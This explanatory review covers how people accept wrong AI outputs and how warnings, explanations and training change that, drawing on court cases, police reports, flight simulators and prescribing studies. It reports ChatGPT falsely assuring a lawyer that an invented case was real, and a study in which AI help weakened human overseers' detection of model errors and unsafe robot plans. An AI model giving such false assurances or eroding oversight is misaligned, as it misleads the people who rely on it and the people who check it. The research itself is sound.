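# How Users' Acceptance of Wrong AI Outputs Responds to Warnings and Training

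## What accepting a wrong AI output means

People who use artificial intelligence (AI) have to decide whether to accept each output. Researchers call accepting a wrong output over-reliance. Psychologists, computer scientists and human factors specialists study how often this happens and whether warnings, explanations or training make it rarer.

*Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, describes an ordinary example. Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on 11 November 2022, and that day Moffatt looked on Air Canada's website for a flight from Vancouver to Toronto. Moffatt asked the site's chatbot about bereavement fares, which are reduced prices offered after a death in the family. The chatbot replied that a passenger who had already travelled could claim the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. Moffatt bought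 two one-way tickets for a little over 1,600 Canadian dollars, applied for the reduced fare well within the 90 days, and then learned that Air Canada did not grant it after travel.

The words "bereavement fares" in the chatbot's reply linked to a page with the correct rule, which excluded claims made after travel. The tribunal did not record whether Moffatt opened the page. Moffatt telephoned the airline that day to ask how large the discount would be, and there is no evidence that anyone on the call mentioned late claims. The tribunal held that Moffatt had relied on the chatbot reasonably, since a customer has no reason to know that one part of a company's website is accurate and another is not. It ordered Air Canada to pay $812.02. Air Canada never explained what kind of chatbot it used, so it is unclear whether a language model produced the reply, but the definitions that follow apply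 either way.

Moffatt's purchase is an example of over-reliance, which *A Survey of AI Reliance* (Eckhardt, Kühl and colleagues, 2024) defines as following incorrect advice. Under-reliance is rejecting correct advice. Appropriate reliance means accepting correct advice and rejecting incorrect advice, so neither accepting everything nor rejecting everything achieves it. Reliance is a behaviour and trust is an attitude, so a person can have one without the other. The survey gives the example of a judge who uses COMPAS, a program that predicts whether a criminal defendant will reoffend. The judge may distrust the program after a bad experience and still base a sentence on its score, for lack of an alternative or to shift responsibility elsewhere.

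The word over-reliance also does not assign blame. The tribunal thought Moffatt's conduct was reasonable, but it was still over-reliance. Some researchers also use the word for delegating a task to a system that should not have been given it, as in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025). The narrower meaning is easier to work with because it requires only that the output was wrong and that the person accepted it.

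Such behaviour may stem from automation bias, a term from aviation research. Romeo and Conti (2025), in *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, describe it as favouring automated recommendations over one's own judgment, even when better information contradicts them. One accepted error does not establish this bias, because a person can also over-rely on an output without having seen any evidence against it. That may be what happened if Moffatt never opened the linked page.

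Romeo and Conti divide the resulting mistakes into two types. An error of commission is acting on a wrong output, as Moffatt did when he bought the tickets. An error of omission is missing a problem because the system did not flag it. Omissions are harder to notice because the user has nothing to accept or reject.

### Three settings

Much of the older research concerns alerts, where a person monitors a process and a system signals when something needs attention. Eckhardt and colleagues describe a conveyor belt with a warning light that comes on when the belt overheats. A worker who relies on the light steps in as soon as it comes on. The worker makes an error of commission by stopping a sound belt because the light came on by mistake, and an error of omission by leaving an overheated belt running because the light stayed dark. The worker can do little other than obey the signal or ignore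 it.

A judge with a risk score or a traveller with a chatbot's reply has more options. Each can adopt the answer, weigh it against another view, or accept only part of it. Partial acceptance matters especially for chatbots because, as Ibrahim and colleagues point out, a language model's output can be partly correct. The reply that Moffatt received was correct that bereavement fares existed but wrong about when a passenger could claim one. Asking whether someone accepted such an answer therefore means asking which part they accepted.

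In the third setting, a person passes on AI-generated text in a report, a court filing or an email to readers who may not know where it came from. In 2025, for example, West Midlands Police in England gave a written risk report to a local safety group, which barred supporters of the football club Maccabi Tel Aviv from a match in Birmingham. The report referred to an earlier match between Maccabi and West Ham that never took place. One interviewee told inspectors that the claim came from a search with Microsoft Copilot, an AI assistant, according to Police Professional's *Government must review public safety at events, says inspectorate* (2026), though the force gave the inspectors contradictory evidence about this. For months the force had blamed the mistake on "social media scraping" or a faulty online search, according to Computing's *West Midlands police admit AI error*.

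The Home Affairs Committee's inquiry report, *Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban* (2026), also traced some of the force's key false claims about disorder in Amsterdam to a Copilot query. Senior officers later repeated these claims in meetings and in evidence to Parliament, and the committee concluded that the force had failed to do "even basic due diligence". It also agreed with the chief inspector of constabulary that confirmation bias had shaped the force's view of the supporters, so the false claims reached people already inclined to believe them.

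When a user puts an assistant's claim into a report, readers of the report don't see any on-screen notice that the assistant can make mistakes. A senior officer who reads the claim in a colleague's report has the same reasons to believe it as anything else a colleague writes.

### From doubt to decision

To avoid the consequences of a wrong AI output, a person ordinarily has to doubt the output, try to check it, find the error, and change the decision. Much of the research does not separate these steps. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026), a review of studies on plausible but false AI answers, distinguishes scepticism, verification and reliance. It also distinguishes attempted from successful verification, because a person can check an output and still miss the error.

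Blanchard and colleagues describe two ways doubt can start. The output may seem implausible, contradict itself, or conflict with what the reader already knows. Or the reader may know that AI outputs often get certain kinds of content wrong, such as numerical claims, policy provisions, medical guidance and citations. Moffatt's question was about a policy provision, so a traveller who knew of that weakness could have doubted the reply without noticing anything odd in it.

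Two New York lawyers failed in different ways along this path. In June 2023, a judge in the US District Court for the Southern District of New York sanctioned them and their firm in *Mata v. Avianca* for submitting court decisions that ChatGPT had invented. Peter LoDuca signed the first filing. He had read it for style and grammar but had looked up none of the cases, and he testified that the idea that they were bogus "never crossed my mind". He trusted the colleague who had written it, whom he had known for more than twenty-five years.

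The colleague, Steven Schwartz, did look up one of the invented cases, *Varghese*, and could not find it. He testified that he thought the case might be unpublished or hard to get hold of. "I just never thought it could be made up," he told the court. If so, his check produced evidence of the error and he did not recognise it. The judge disbelieved parts of this account and found bad faith, including "conscious avoidance". If the judge was right, Schwartz failed at a later step, because he had enough grounds to know that something was wrong and went ahead anyway. Someone who saw only the filing could not tell which step had failed or which remedy might have helped.

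Schwartz also asked ChatGPT whether *Varghese* was a real case, and got the reply that it was and that he could find it in the standard legal databases. (His accounts of when and why he asked conflicted.) This was also an attempt at verification, but it had little chance of success because he was using the system that produced the error to check for it.

Arithmetic partly explains why a remedy can work at one step and fail at the next. In an invented example, 100 people receive the same wrong answer and 20 of them doubt it. Half of the doubters check, one in five checkers finds the error, and everyone who finds it changes the decision. Two people therefore reject the wrong answer and 98 accept it. If a warning triples the number of doubters to 60 and the later steps stay the same, 30 people check, six find the error, and 94 still accept the answer. A researcher who asked people about their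 doubts would report a large effect, while one who counted decisions might well report none, and the two findings would be consistent.

A link to a source makes checking easier, but it does not help a reader who feels no need to check, as in the Air Canada case, where the link was available throughout. The steps also do not have to happen in order. Blanchard and colleagues observe that people may know an answer needs checking and rely on it anyway, or reject it without having found anything wrong with it. This last possibility makes it especially hard to judge a remedy. Suppose that ten of the 60 doubters refuse the answer without checking it. Acceptance of the wrong answer falls, which looks like progress, but the same ten people would presumably have refused a right answer too, so they have become harder to persuade without getting better at telling right from wrong.

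### Why people accept wrong outputs

Checking an AI output takes effort. Romeo and Conti relate automation bias to the "cognitive miser" hypothesis, which holds that people spend as little mental effort as they can. They also report from earlier reviews that undue trust becomes more likely as an output becomes harder to verify and as the user's mental load grows. Users who skip checking are not necessarily lazy. People turn to an AI system to save time, and they save none if checking an answer takes as long as working it out.

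Fluent text sounds reliable. Readers have learned to look for the signs of carelessness that careless human authors often leave, but Blanchard and colleagues note that true and false chatbot answers can be equally fluent, confident and coherent. Ibrahim and colleagues argue that users mistake polish for reliability, especially when the output has the citations and assertive phrasing of an expert or agrees with what the user already believes. Schwartz said much the same of the invented cases, which had captions, judges' names and detailed facts. This explanation has limits, though, because the judge called the legal analysis in *Varghese* "gibberish", so its polish could convince only someone who did not read it closely.

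Users may accept a wrong output because most earlier outputs were right. A system that rarely errs gives its users little reason to keep checking, so greater accuracy can increase automation bias, as Romeo and Conti point out. For someone who has seen 99 correct answers, accepting the hundredth unchecked is reasonable, but it is still over-reliance if that answer is wrong. This reason fits alarms and tools in daily use better than it fits the court cases, since Schwartz had never used ChatGPT before.

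The users who most need an answer are often the least able to see that it is wrong, because they are asking about something they do not know. Schwartz, who practised in state courts, was researching a point of federal bankruptcy law that was new to him, and his firm's legal database gave only limited access to federal cases. Expertise helps, but Romeo and Conti note that experienced users show automation bias too.

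These reasons act at different steps. Fluent output and the AI's good record keep users from doubting an answer, the effort involved discourages them from checking it, and a lack of knowledge makes their checks fail. No single remedy obviously addresses all of these reasons.

### The remedies

The simplest remedy is a general warning that the AI can err, worded the same for every output, such as "ChatGPT can make mistakes." A specific warning marks a particular output, or a kind of task, as likely to be wrong. Confidence cues use wording, a score, colour or highlighting to show the system's estimate of how likely an answer is to be right. Explanations give the user reasons for the output, sometimes with sources to look up. AI literacy training teaches people how AI systems work, where they fail and how to check them, separately from any individual answer. Feedback tells users whether an output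 they accepted or rejected was right, so they can adjust before the next decision.

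## How acceptance is measured

Researchers must know that an output was wrong before they can count its acceptance as a mistake. Many therefore use planted errors, which are wrong outputs they insert deliberately. Others use questions with established answers and note which ones the AI got wrong. Participants then work through a series of outputs, and the researchers calculate the share of wrong outputs that participants accept (the over-reliance rate) and the share of right outputs that they reject (the under-reliance rate).

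An overall acceptance rate cannot replace these two figures. In *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025) imagine an AI that is right on seven of ten yes-or-no decisions, and a person who accepts seven of its ten recommendations. The acceptance rate is 70% whichever seven the person accepts, but they get all ten decisions right if they accept the seven correct recommendations and only four right if they accept all three wrong ones.

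Accuracy alone is also a poor guide. Someone who accepted seven of those ten recommendations at random would make 5.8 correct decisions on average, while someone who accepted all ten without looking would make seven. Schoeffer and colleagues conclude that a change to an AI system can raise accuracy merely because people accept more of its recommendations.

### Answering before or after the AI

In a one-stage design, people see the question and the AI's answer together and respond once. In a two-stage design, they answer alone, then see the AI's answer and may revise. In *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023) borrowed the two-stage design from psychological research on how people take advice from each other, because a final answer that matches the AI's does not prove that the AI influenced it.

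The choice of design can greatly change the measured over-reliance rate, as an invented example shows. One hundred people answer a yes-or-no question on which the AI is wrong. Forty would have got it wrong anyway, and the AI persuades 20 of the other 60. In a one-stage design, the researcher counts all 60 people who gave the AI's wrong answer and records an over-reliance rate of 60%. In a two-stage design, the researcher excludes the 40 who agreed with the AI from the start and records 20 out of 60, or 33%, although the people and their susceptibility to the AI are the same.

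One-stage designs can also change how people behave. In *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024) argue that paid online participants have little stake in a question and, if they see the AI's answer at once, little reason to work on it. They warn that this can produce "artificially high over-reliance rates". They had participants answer alone first to imitate a student who tries a problem before checking with ChatGPT.

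The two-stage design, in which people answer before they see the AI's answer, has the opposite weakness. Schoeffer and colleagues point out that people may stick to their first answer because they have already given it, and that many real decisions involve no separate first answer. For example, a traveller who asks a chatbot about refund rules often has no opinion beforehand. Answering first also resembles cognitive forcing, a remedy in which the interface makes people think before they see or accept the AI's answer. Even the control group in a two-stage trial therefore receives something like a remedy.

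Researchers who prefer the one-stage design can add a comparison group that answers without AI. In the example, 40% of that group would be wrong, compared with 60% of those who saw the AI's answer, so the AI caused about 20 extra wrong answers per hundred people. The comparison does not show which people answered wrongly because of the AI.

### Switching, resisting and moving part of the way

Two-stage answers allow finer measures. The first answer, the advice and the final answer can each be right or wrong, which gives eight combinations. Schemmer and colleagues exclude the four in which the person and the AI agreed from the start, because nobody can tell whom the person relied on. From the rest they calculate two ratios, whose terms *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024) sets out in full:

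- Relative AI reliance = switches from a wrong first answer to right advice ÷ all cases with a wrong first answer and right advice
- Relative self-reliance = right first answers kept against wrong advice ÷ all cases with a right first answer and wrong advice

Relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance both run from 0 to 1, and a person who relies on AI appropriately scores 1 on both. In the invented example, 40 of the 60 people whose first answer was right kept it, so relative self-reliance was 0.67. The example includes no right advice, so it can't be used to measure relative AI reliance.

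Reporting only one of these ratios can make a harmful change look helpful. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), participants whose explanations included examples were between 0.3 and 32.9 percentage points better at switching to right advice than those who saw only which features had driven the AI's answer. But they were also between 1.0 and 24.6 points worse at resisting wrong advice than participants who saw no explanation. The ranges are wide, but both effects are in the direction that would be expected if the examples simply made the AI more persuasive.

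Ratios with similar names do not always cover the same cases. Suppose a person's first answer to a multiple-choice question is wrong and the AI recommends a different wrong answer. Schemmer and colleagues' ratios leave this case out, but Bo and colleagues count a switch to the AI's answer as over-reliance because the advice did not help. In Bo and colleagues' data on law-school admission questions, participants' first answers were right only 36.0% of the time. Much of the wrong advice therefore went to people who were already wrong, so whether these switches are counted could affect the results considerably.

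For numerical estimates, researchers often use weight of advice:

Weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

A person who first guesses that a jar holds 300 chickpeas, sees the AI's estimate of 500 and settles on 400 has moved halfway to the advice, so the weight is 0.5. A weight of 0 means the person ignored the advice, and 1 means they fully adopted it. The weight is below 0 when someone moves away from the advice and above 1 when they overshoot it. The formula becomes unstable when the advice is close to the first guess. One participant in Bo and colleagues' study guessed 600, saw advice of 544 and then answered 4,480, which gives a weight of −69.3. Bo and colleagues dropped such extreme values.

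Weight of advice is a matter of degree, so researchers must choose a cut-off to calculate an acceptance rate, and that choice can change the rate for the same answers. Bo and colleagues found that 79.7% of trials counted as reliance when almost any movement towards the advice qualified, 60.7% when people had to move more than half the way, and 32.7% when they had to move nearly the whole way.

The formula also leaves out the true value. If the jar holds 403 chickpeas, someone who changes their estimate from 200 to the advised 300 has a weight of 1. They have followed wrong advice, but their estimate is now closer to the truth. Bo and colleagues treat this as helpful reliance and count over-reliance only when following the advice fails to improve the estimate.

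### Sensitivity and response criterion

Over-reliance can fall because people get better at spotting wrong outputs, or only because they become less willing to accept any output. Signal detection theory provides a separate measure of each. In its simplest form, the user forms an impression of how sound each output is and accepts those that seem sounder than some cut-off. Right outputs seem sounder on average, but some wrong outputs seem sounder than some right ones.

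Sensitivity is the distance between the average impressions that right and wrong outputs make on the user. The response criterion is the position of the user's cut-off for accepting an output. Researchers estimate both from H, the share of right outputs that the user accepts, and F, the share of wrong outputs that the user accepts. F is the over-reliance rate, and H is one minus the under-reliance rate.

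- Sensitivity: d′ = z(H) − z(F)
- Response criterion: c = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]

The function z converts a proportion into a position on the bell-shaped normal curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. That proportion of the area under the curve lies below the position, so z(0.5) is 0, z(0.9) is 1.28 and z(0.1) is −1.28. A user who accepts right and wrong outputs equally often has a sensitivity of 0. A negative criterion means the user generally tends to accept outputs, and a positive one means the user generally tends to reject them.

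In another invented example, an AI gives a user 80 right answers and 20 wrong ones. Whenever the user rejects an answer, he works it out alone and is right half the time. At first he accepts 72 of the right answers and 14 of the wrong ones. He rejects the remaining eight right answers and six wrong ones, gets seven of those 14 right alone, and ends with 79 correct. The table compares this with what he does after either a warning or good training.

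| | At first | After a warning | After good training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted (of 80) | 72 | 60 | 72 |
| Wrong answers accepted (of 20) | 14 | 9 | 8 |
| Over-reliance rate | 70% | 45% | 40% |
| Under-reliance rate | 10% | 25% | 10% |
| Correct overall (of 100) | 79 | 75.5 | 82 |
| Sensitivity (d′) | 0.76 | 0.80 | 1.53 |
| Response criterion (c) | −0.90 | −0.27 | −0.51 |

The warning cuts over-reliance from 70% to 45%, but the user also rejects 12 more right answers and ends up with fewer correct answers than before. An experiment that showed people only planted errors would miss this loss, and the warning would look almost as successful as the training. Sensitivity hardly changes. If it had stayed at exactly 0.76 while the user became cautious enough to accept only 60 right answers, he would have accepted about 9.3 wrong ones. He accepted 9, so general caution explains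 nearly all of the fall in over-reliance.

The training doubles his sensitivity, because this time he rejects six more wrong answers and no more right ones. His criterion also shifts, since he accepts 80 answers in total, down from 86.

The differences would be larger with yes-or-no questions, because rejecting a right answer always produces an error and rejecting a wrong one always produces a correct answer. In that case, 78 answers would be correct at first, 71 after the warning and 84 after the training.

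A warning like this one can still be useful, even though it does not help users tell which answers are wrong. If the acceptance rates stayed the same, it would raise accuracy whenever the AI was right less than 62.5% of the time, because there would then be enough wrong answers for users to catch by being more cautious. It would also be worthwhile if errors made by following the AI did more than 1.7 times as much harm as errors users make alone, as might happen in medicine or law.

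Some measures that seem to capture this ability are also affected by how cautious people are. Bo and colleagues divide the rate at which people follow helpful advice by the rate at which they follow unhelpful advice, and treat a ratio above 1 as appropriate reliance. For the acceptance rates in the table, this ratio is 1.29 at first, 1.67 after the warning and 2.25 after the training. The warning raises the ratio by almost a third while sensitivity barely changes, because under the signal detection model the ratio rises as people accept less, even if their sensitivity stays fixed. A higher ratio is therefore weak evidence that people have become better at spotting errors.

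Sensitivity takes many outputs to estimate reliably. If the warned user had accepted one more wrong answer, his d′ would have fallen from 0.80 to 0.67, so the apparent gain from 0.76 to 0.80 is smaller than the effect of a single answer. Many experiments contain only one or two planted errors per person. A participant who accepts all or none of them has an F of 1 or 0, for which z is infinite. Researchers then have to combine participants' data or adjust the figures.

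Readiness to accept can also rise without any gain in sensitivity. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) asked 240 people to judge used-car prices with help from an AI that combined photographs with technical specifications. Some participants also saw the AI's separate conclusions from the photographs and the specifications. The researchers expected this to help people override bad advice, especially when the two conclusions conflicted.

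The cars were chosen to make the AI right 75% of the time whether or not the two conclusions agreed, so agreement did not indicate whether its advice was correct. Participants who saw the conclusions agree accepted the AI's advice more often, whether it was right or wrong. Seeing the conclusions conflict did not change participants' decisions.

### When AI help hides AI errors

In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) give a larger example of accuracy hiding a change in which errors people catch. Researchers at Sampura Research led the project, and its many co-authors included one at Stanford University and one at the UK AI Security Institute. They collected 35,613 judgements from 416 paid online raters on 3,957 questions. Some questions were factual, while others resembled decisions a person supervising an AI system might face, such as whether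 a household robot should carry out a task or whether an AI assistant's message was deceptive.

Some raters worked alone. Others saw up to three candidate answers from Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, each with a short reason, in random order and with no indication of which one the model preferred. A third group worked with Google's Gemini 3 Flash, which divided each question into smaller ones and filled in the answers it was confident about. At least three raters judged each question in each setup, and the researchers took the most common answer as the group's.

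Overall accuracy hardly changed, at 62.5% without help, 61.7% with Sonnet's candidates and 64.5% with Gemini's subtasks. The researchers split the questions by whether the model had answered them correctly on its own. Where Sonnet had been wrong, raters were right 36.7% of the time alone and 20.6% with its help. Where Gemini had been wrong, its help lowered raters' accuracy from 36.2% to 21.8%. Where the models had been right, accuracy rose by 7.3 points with Sonnet's help and 11.5 points with Gemini's.

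These changes nearly cancel out for someone who wants a correct answer. Sonnet was wrong on about 35% of the questions. Unaided raters corrected it on 12.7% of all questions, and the lower success rate with help implies that assisted raters did so on only about 7%. Gains on the questions that Sonnet got right made up for almost all of that loss. But an organisation that employs people specifically to catch the model's mistakes would lose over two-fifths of what they contribute.

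The help also made raters more likely to accept robot plans as safe, including unsafe ones. Working alone, they correctly identified 89.7% of detailed unsafe plans. With help, they identified 81.2% or 84.9%, depending on the model, while their accuracy on safe plans rose.

Shi and colleagues do not treat these differences as proven effects of the help, because they ran the arrangements as separate studies and their records do not show that they assigned raters at random. Also, "wrong" refers to the answer the model gave by itself, not to what raters saw on the screen. On two sets of factual questions, the models had web search when they answered alone but not when they assisted raters, so the help could contain errors that the model's own answers did not, or the reverse. The fall from 36.7% to 20.6% therefore measures how often people corrected the model's errors, which is related to over-reliance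 but is not the same as how often they accepted a wrong answer shown to them.

A closer measure comes from questions where Sonnet's preferred candidate was wrong but the right answer was also on the list. Among raters who chose a listed candidate, only 11% picked the right one on the deception questions, and 16% on questions about which of two chatbot replies a user had preferred. Choosing at random from a list of at most three would have produced at least 33%. Raters did not know which candidate Sonnet preferred, so they cannot simply have deferred to its ranking. They may have found its reasons for the wrong answer more convincing, or shared its mistake.

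Shi and colleagues also found and corrected two faults in their data before calculating the figures above. On one set of questions, the unaided group had about seven answers per question because it included data from earlier work, while the assisted groups had about three. A majority vote among seven people is usually more accurate than one among three, so the AI's help appeared harmful only because fewer people had voted. On another set, software discarded 25.8% of unaided answers because of their formatting but almost none of the answers given with Gemini's help, which accounted for most of Gemini's apparent benefit there.

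### Measuring acceptance in generated text

Someone who asks an AI for a report or an itinerary can accept some parts and reject others, so the most direct measure of acceptance is to plant errors in the AI's text and count how many reach the finished work. *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) used this method with 77 participants from two universities. Participants summarised a scientific article with a chatbot that had been given 11 errors to insert, and planned a trip to Copenhagen with one that had been given 20, such as false admission prices. The researchers instructed the chatbot to defend its errors if participants questioned them.

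For both tasks, the over-reliance score was the share of planted errors that remained in the participant's text. Liu and colleagues also had participants rank 15 items by their usefulness for survival on the moon or in a desert, once with the chatbot and once without. For this task, they measured over-reliance as how much further participants' rankings were from an expert ranking with the chatbot than without it.

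A count of the errors left in a participant's final work is easy to understand but can mislead. A participant who leaves the museums out of an itinerary avoids every false admission price without noticing any of them. The count also omits true statements that participants discarded, so someone who distrusts the whole text can score as well as someone who finds the errors in it.

Similarity scores measure how closely a finished text follows the AI's draft. The simplest is Jaccard similarity, which is the number of distinct words found in both texts divided by the number found in either. It is 1 when both texts use the same words and 0 when they have none in common. Other scores compare grammatical structure, emotional tone or meaning. To compare meaning, the researcher uses a language model to convert each text into a list of numbers, then calculates how similar the lists are.

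These scores need a baseline, since two people who write about the same subject will use many of the same words. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (Welzel and Vincent, 2026) had 47 people write two pieces about a short story by O. Henry, one with an AI suggestion on the screen and one without. It compared each piece to the AI suggestion for its task, even if the writer had not seen it.

Those unaided pieces already scored 0.642 on meaning, which someone who didn't know they were unaided might mistake for heavy copying. The pieces written with the suggestion scored 0.676, a difference that could be due to chance. Jaccard similarity rose from 0.093 to 0.108, and matches in tone rose from 0.040 to 0.092. Most of the increase came from a task in which the AI supplied a complete answer. Where it supplied bullet points, only tone became measurably closer to the suggestion.

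Welzel and Vincent measured what they call adoption, which they distinguish from over-reliance. They had checked the suggestions for accuracy, so following one was not a mistake. Similarity to the AI's text would be a poor measure of over-reliance even if the suggestions contained planted errors. For example, an AI draft might contain 100 different words and one error, a refund deadline of 90 days. A user who changes only the number has fixed the error, but their text still has a Jaccard similarity of 0.98 with the draft. Another user who rewrites the passage but keeps the 90 days has accepted the error and may score near zero.

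### Copying, scrolling and other traces

Researchers can also record how people work. Liu and colleagues used a browser extension to log clicks, scrolling, typing, copying and pauses. They cut the logs into overlapping windows of 10 to 60 seconds and used software to group those with similar sequences of actions. Of 154 groups, 54 passed their consistency tests on data they had held back, and 18 of those were associated with clearly high or low over-reliance.

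In the trip-planning task, participants with high over-reliance scores copied and pasted five or six times a minute, often whole paragraphs, and edited little. Those with low scores copied and pasted one to three times a minute and sometimes revised what they had pasted. In the summarising and trip-planning tasks, no group with high scores had a period of reading the instructions near the start. One participant with a low score recalled having "a rough outline in my mind" before using the chatbot.

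When ranking survival items, participants with high scores went back to the chatbot's list for each item and switched between windows three or four times in ten seconds. Those with low scores read the chatbot's answer, then ranked the items themselves. In the summarising task, high scorers scrolled through long stretches of the text and pasted long passages near the end, while low scorers made small edits at particular places.

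Only nine participants showed the last of the five patterns. They paused for a long time over the ranking task, so a simple count of pauses would have made them look careful, but they then asked the chatbot a question and adopted its answer. Like Schwartz, who asked ChatGPT whether its invented case was real, they seem to have had a doubt and asked the system that made the error to resolve it.

Liu and colleagues hope that software might one day use traces like these to step in while a person is still working. So far the traces are only correlated with over-reliance in a small sample, and the correlations differ from task to task. Each window is also labeled with the participant's over-reliance score for the entire task, so it is unknown whether a planted error was on the screen during a particular burst of copying. Copying quickly from a correct answer is efficient, but it looks the same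 in the log as copying from a wrong one.

### What people say about their trust

Asking people how much they trust an AI is easier than using any of these methods, but people can rely on a system they distrust, as the judge did with the COMPAS score. Schoeffer and colleagues point out that time pressure, perceived risk and self-confidence also affect whether people rely on a system. Trust also usually concerns the system as a whole, while over-reliance concerns a particular output.

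Questions about reliance itself predict behaviour only somewhat better. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants' self-reported reliance on an AI had a correlation of 0.425 with how often they agreed with its recommendations, so it accounted for about 18% of the variation in agreement. Participants who used the underlying evidence in their decisions tended to report relying less on the system, and those who used its explanations tended to report relying on it more.

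People may also be unable to report accurately how an AI influenced them. In Welzel and Vincent's experiment, 37 of the 47 participants said they had used the suggestion. Most of the 37 said it gave them direction, and only ten mentioned its wording. No one mentioned tone in the answers that Welzel and Vincent report, although tone was the feature of the texts that had moved most consistently towards the AI's.

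Even an accurate self-report of how often a person follows an AI doesn't show whether the outputs they accepted were right. Two people may both truthfully say that they follow the AI four times out of five, while the answers one rejects are mostly wrong and the other rejects answers at random.

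## Alerts in simulators, experiments and hospital records

In the 1990s the psychologists Linda Skitka and Kathleen Mosier, working with NASA, suspected that cockpit computers meant to reduce human error were also causing new kinds of error. They called the problem automation bias, divided the errors into those of commission and omission, and measured both in flight simulators. Researchers who study prescribing software and chatbots still use their terms.

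### The cockpit experiments

Skitka's final report to NASA, *Automation*, describes an experiment with 80 students. Each completed eight simulated flights of a little over eight minutes. They used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target while watching a map and a set of gauges. Whenever a gauge entered its red zone or the aircraft passed a marked point on the map, they had to press a particular button. Half the students also had an automated aid that announced these events and recommended a response. These students knew the aid might miss an event or give a wrong instruction, and that the gauges and map were always accurate.

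The aid was right about 88 of the 100 events. It failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction for another six. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, or 41%, while students without it missed 0.18 of the same six, or 3%. Students with the aid also obeyed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, or 65%, although the gauges or map showed that each one was wrong. Nearly a quarter obeyed all six.

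The 3% makes the unaided students look somewhat more accurate than they were, because Skitka counted any button press as noticing one of the six events, even if it was the wrong button. These students got about 18% of the 88 ordinary events wrong. But she scored both groups the same way, so the aid still explains the gap between 3% and 41%.

Students with the aid still gave more correct responses overall, 88.7 out of 100 compared with 83.7 for those without it. A student who followed every instruction from the aid without looking at the gauges would have got 88 right. Checking the aid's instructions as well would have improved on that, but students who had to monitor everything themselves made more mistakes than the aid did.

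On average, the students guessed that the aid was right between 81% and 82% of the time, when the true figure was 94%, but they mostly did not act on their doubt. Those who thought it gave more wrong instructions made fewer errors, but Skitka asked them only afterwards, so these may be the students who had looked at the gauges and noticed the aid's mistakes. Students who agreed that the aid let them off-load responsibility for the gauges and map made more errors of both kinds.

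Trained pilots also followed false alarms. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) describes simulated flights from Los Angeles to San Francisco in which the cockpit's alert display showed a false engine fire warning. The researchers had reminded the pilots beforehand that five other indicators of a fire were available. Nearly all of them shut down an engine anyway. In a questionnaire afterwards, they said that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire and that without other signs it would be safer to leave the engine running.

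In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues tried to make pilots more careful by holding them accountable for their performance, but this had no significant effect. Pilots who already felt accountable double-checked the automation more often and made fewer errors, but conscientiousness might explain all three without one causing another. Pilots also tended to "remember" cues they had expected to see but that were not there. A pilot asked later why he trusted an alert may therefore honestly describe a check that never happened.

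### What instructions and training changed

Skitka's team then tested several remedies on 144 students, who worked either alone or in pairs. Some were told that they could check the aid's instructions against the gauges and map, and others were told that they had to. A third group was also told to check every instruction, and was taught about errors of commission and omission, why people make them and how to avoid them. Half of the participants saw the word "Verify" with each instruction from the aid.

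Only the lesson about the two kinds of error made students less likely to obey wrong instructions. Students who received it obeyed an average of 2.59 of the six, or 43%, compared with 3.84, or 64%, for those who were told only that they could check. Students who were told that they must check obeyed 3.31, a difference that could be due to chance. Neither the word "Verify" nor a second crew member had a measurable effect. None of these measures reduced errors of omission.

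The "Verify" warning was general, so it did not help students choose which instructions to check, and checking every instruction would have distracted them from the joystick.

The lesson's success is harder to interpret because Skitka reports no figures for how often the trained students disregarded correct instructions. They may have become better at spotting wrong instructions or only more reluctant to obey any. Their rate of omissions did not change, which suggests they did not watch the gauges more closely in general.

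### Wrong and missing alerts in prescribing

Doctors' prescribing software also raises alerts, usually when a medicine could harm the patient or interact with another. In *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues (2017) tested 120 Australian medical students in the last two years of their degree. Each student entered prescriptions for nine invented patients, and each patient's list of three or eight medicines included one that was clearly unsafe.

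For three patients, the software correctly raised an alert about the unsafe medicine. For another three it raised no alerts, and the students knew it was not checking. For the remaining three it missed the unsafe medicine and raised a false alert about a safe one. The students could look up any medicine in a standard reference from the same screen. Lyell and colleagues had also given them a general warning that the alerts were highly accurate but occasionally wrong and should be double-checked.

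| | No alerts | Correct alerts | Wrong alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prescribed the unsafe medicine | 49.1% | 8.3% | 77.8% |
| Withheld a safe medicine | 7.4% | 5.3% | 64.3% |

The students were poor at finding unsafe medicines by themselves, which accounts for most of the 77.8%. The failed alerts added 28.7 percentage points. False alerts had a larger effect, raising the share of safe medicines that students withheld by 56.9 points.

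The students could partly tell true alerts from false ones, but they were strongly inclined to obey both. They obeyed 91.7% of the true alerts and 64.3% of the false ones. Pooled across all students, these rates give a sensitivity of about 1.0 and a response criterion of about −0.9.

Software with this effect could still be worth having, because its alerts would reduce the number of unsafe prescriptions if they caught more than about 41% of them. This assumes that students would behave the same way whatever the system's record. The calculation also leaves out the safe medicines that patients would go without. It is based on an artificial experiment in which the software failed for half of the patients it checked and no real patient could be harmed.

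Lyell and colleagues expected interruptions and longer case histories to increase automation bias, as the theory about mental load predicts. Neither did, but this is weak evidence against the theory because the long cases were hardly more difficult than the short ones. Students without alerts missed 48.3% of the unsafe medicines in the long cases and 45.8% in the short ones.

### Why most alerts are false

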